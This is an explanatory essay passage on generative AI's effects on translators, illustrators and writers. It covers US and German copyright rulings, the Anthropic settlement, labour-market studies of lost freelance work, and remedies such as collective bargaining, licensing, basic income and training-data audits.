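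In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, according to Taft's *Two Federal Judges Rule In Separate Cases*. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirate sites, as Crowell's *AI companies prevail in path breaking decisions on fair use* explains. The authors who sued had not shown that Claude could reproduce much of their work.

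Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 per book. By the time a judge gave final approval in July 2026, authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books covered (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, and the judge rejected objections that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

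The settlement money compensates rights holders for piracy, so a translator whose books weren't in the pirate libraries gets nothing, however many clients she has lost. The case also suited a class action because Anthropic had obtained all the books in much the same way. Cooper and colleagues think class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because it varies so much from book to book.

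The first US appeal ruling on AI training came that September, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had trained a rival search tool on summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose. She noted that Ross's tool was not generative.

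Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to spread to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The emphasis on competition could matter to translators, because a translation engine trained on their work and sold to their clients resembles Ross's product more than a general chatbot does.

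Extracting works from a model matters more in Germany, where a Munich court ruled in July 2026 for GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, against the AI music company Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court held that a model contains copies of any songs people can retrieve from it, much as an MP3 file does. That contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

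One American legal theory connects copying to lost income. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered whether AI-generated books might dilute the market for human-written ones even without copying any particular book. He ruled for Meta in 2025 because the writers who sued had too little evidence of market dilution, but said unlicensed training would be unlawful in "many circumstances" (Insurance Journal (2025)). According to McDermott Will & Emery, they had no data linking Meta's model to lost sales or licensing value. Future plaintiffs will therefore need evidence of the model's effect on the market as well as evidence about the model itself.

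### How much work has disappeared

Some of the best evidence comes from online freelance markets. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the platform Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to people in occupations less exposed to AI, those who sold writing services got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, and a strong record of past work didn't protect them.

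Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied clients' job advertisements and found larger effects. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that AI could easily automate, such as writing and coding, fell by 21 percent relative to those for work that depends more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent.

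Translators began losing work earlier. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. For each extra percentage point that machine translation use rose in an area, translators' employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that without the rise in machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs.

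In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to respond, so these shares may be too high.

A Danish study, however, found no clear effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official pay records, and could rule out average changes of more than a percent or two. The occupations included journalism and marketing, but not translation or illustration. Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining freelance jobs were somewhat more complex and better paid.

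These findings can be consistent, because a client can stop hiring a freelancer immediately, while an employer is slower to dismiss staff or cut their pay. It seems fairly clear that some freelancers lost work, but much less clear that creative workers as a whole became poorer. The studies end in 2023 or 2024, so they don't cover the effects of the much stronger models of 2026.

### Why testing the model can't measure the loss

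Suppose an agency pays translators 12 cents a word for a million words a year, or $120,000. It then has a model write the first drafts and pays translators 5 cents a word to correct them. Their total pay is:

total pay = price per word × number of words

If lower prices lead clients to order 1.5 million words, translators receive $75,000. They break even at 2.4 million words and receive $150,000 at 3 million. The model is identical in all three cases, so an auditor could not predict which one will happen by testing its output. That depends on what clients want, how agencies set their rates and how many other translators are looking for work.

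A better model may even reduce translators' income further. If it makes fewer mistakes, it will score higher on a test of translation quality, and the agency may stop paying anyone to correct it. Mökander and colleagues concede in their blueprint that such harms are largely beyond the scope of audits.

### Agreements, payments and public support

Collective bargaining deals most directly with how employers use the technology. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. The agreement's effect on employment is hard to isolate because studios were also making fewer series for other reasons.

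Most translators and illustrators are freelancers, and American competition law can treat freelancers who agree on prices as a cartel. Since 2022, the EU has been more lenient towards self-employed people who work alone.

Licensing pays people for the use of existing work. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, to let an AI company train on their books for three years. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief against OpenAI that such deals prove a licensing market exists, so unlicensed training deprives owners of income. But one payment of $2,500 wouldn't replace the income from a career, and many commercial translators have signed their rights over to clients, who would receive the fee instead.

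Retraining has a mixed record. Benjamin Hyman studied American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, comparing applicants for aid who happened to get more lenient officials with those who got stricter ones. Workers who received retraining and income support earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Many of these workers came from manufacturing, and a freelance illustrator may find it harder to prove that she has lost a job.

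From 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 randomly chosen artists and arts workers €325 a week. They spent more time on creative work than similar applicants who weren't chosen, and were less likely to go without basic necessities. In 2025 the government decided to follow this with a permanent scheme. Recipients don't have to prove that a model copied their work or that they lost clients to AI, though the support wasn't designed as a response to AI.

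Taxes could fund such support and also change employers' incentives. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. This gap can make automation profitable even when a machine does the job no better than a person. They propose narrowing it, but their case rests on an economic model, and no comparable trial has measured how much work this would preserve for writers or translators.

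### What an auditor could still contribute

Records of training data would help auditors detect copying. An auditor with access to Anthropic's files could have found the pirated library, while someone who only questioned Claude might have found nothing. A complete list of the works used would also show writers which developers to ask for payment. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but these only partly replace a complete list because they don't have to name every book.

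Impact assessments could help with lost work if they examined the company that buys the model. A publisher could report how many translations it commissioned before and after adopting the software, what it paid per word and how long the corrections took. An auditor could check these figures against invoices. The EU's AI Act doesn't require such reports or checks, because translating books isn't one of its high-risk uses. A union could demand them in a contract.

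Such a report would still leave out people the publisher never hired. Most of the 28,000 missing jobs in Frey and Llanos-Paredes's estimate were never created, so no company could list people who had lost them.
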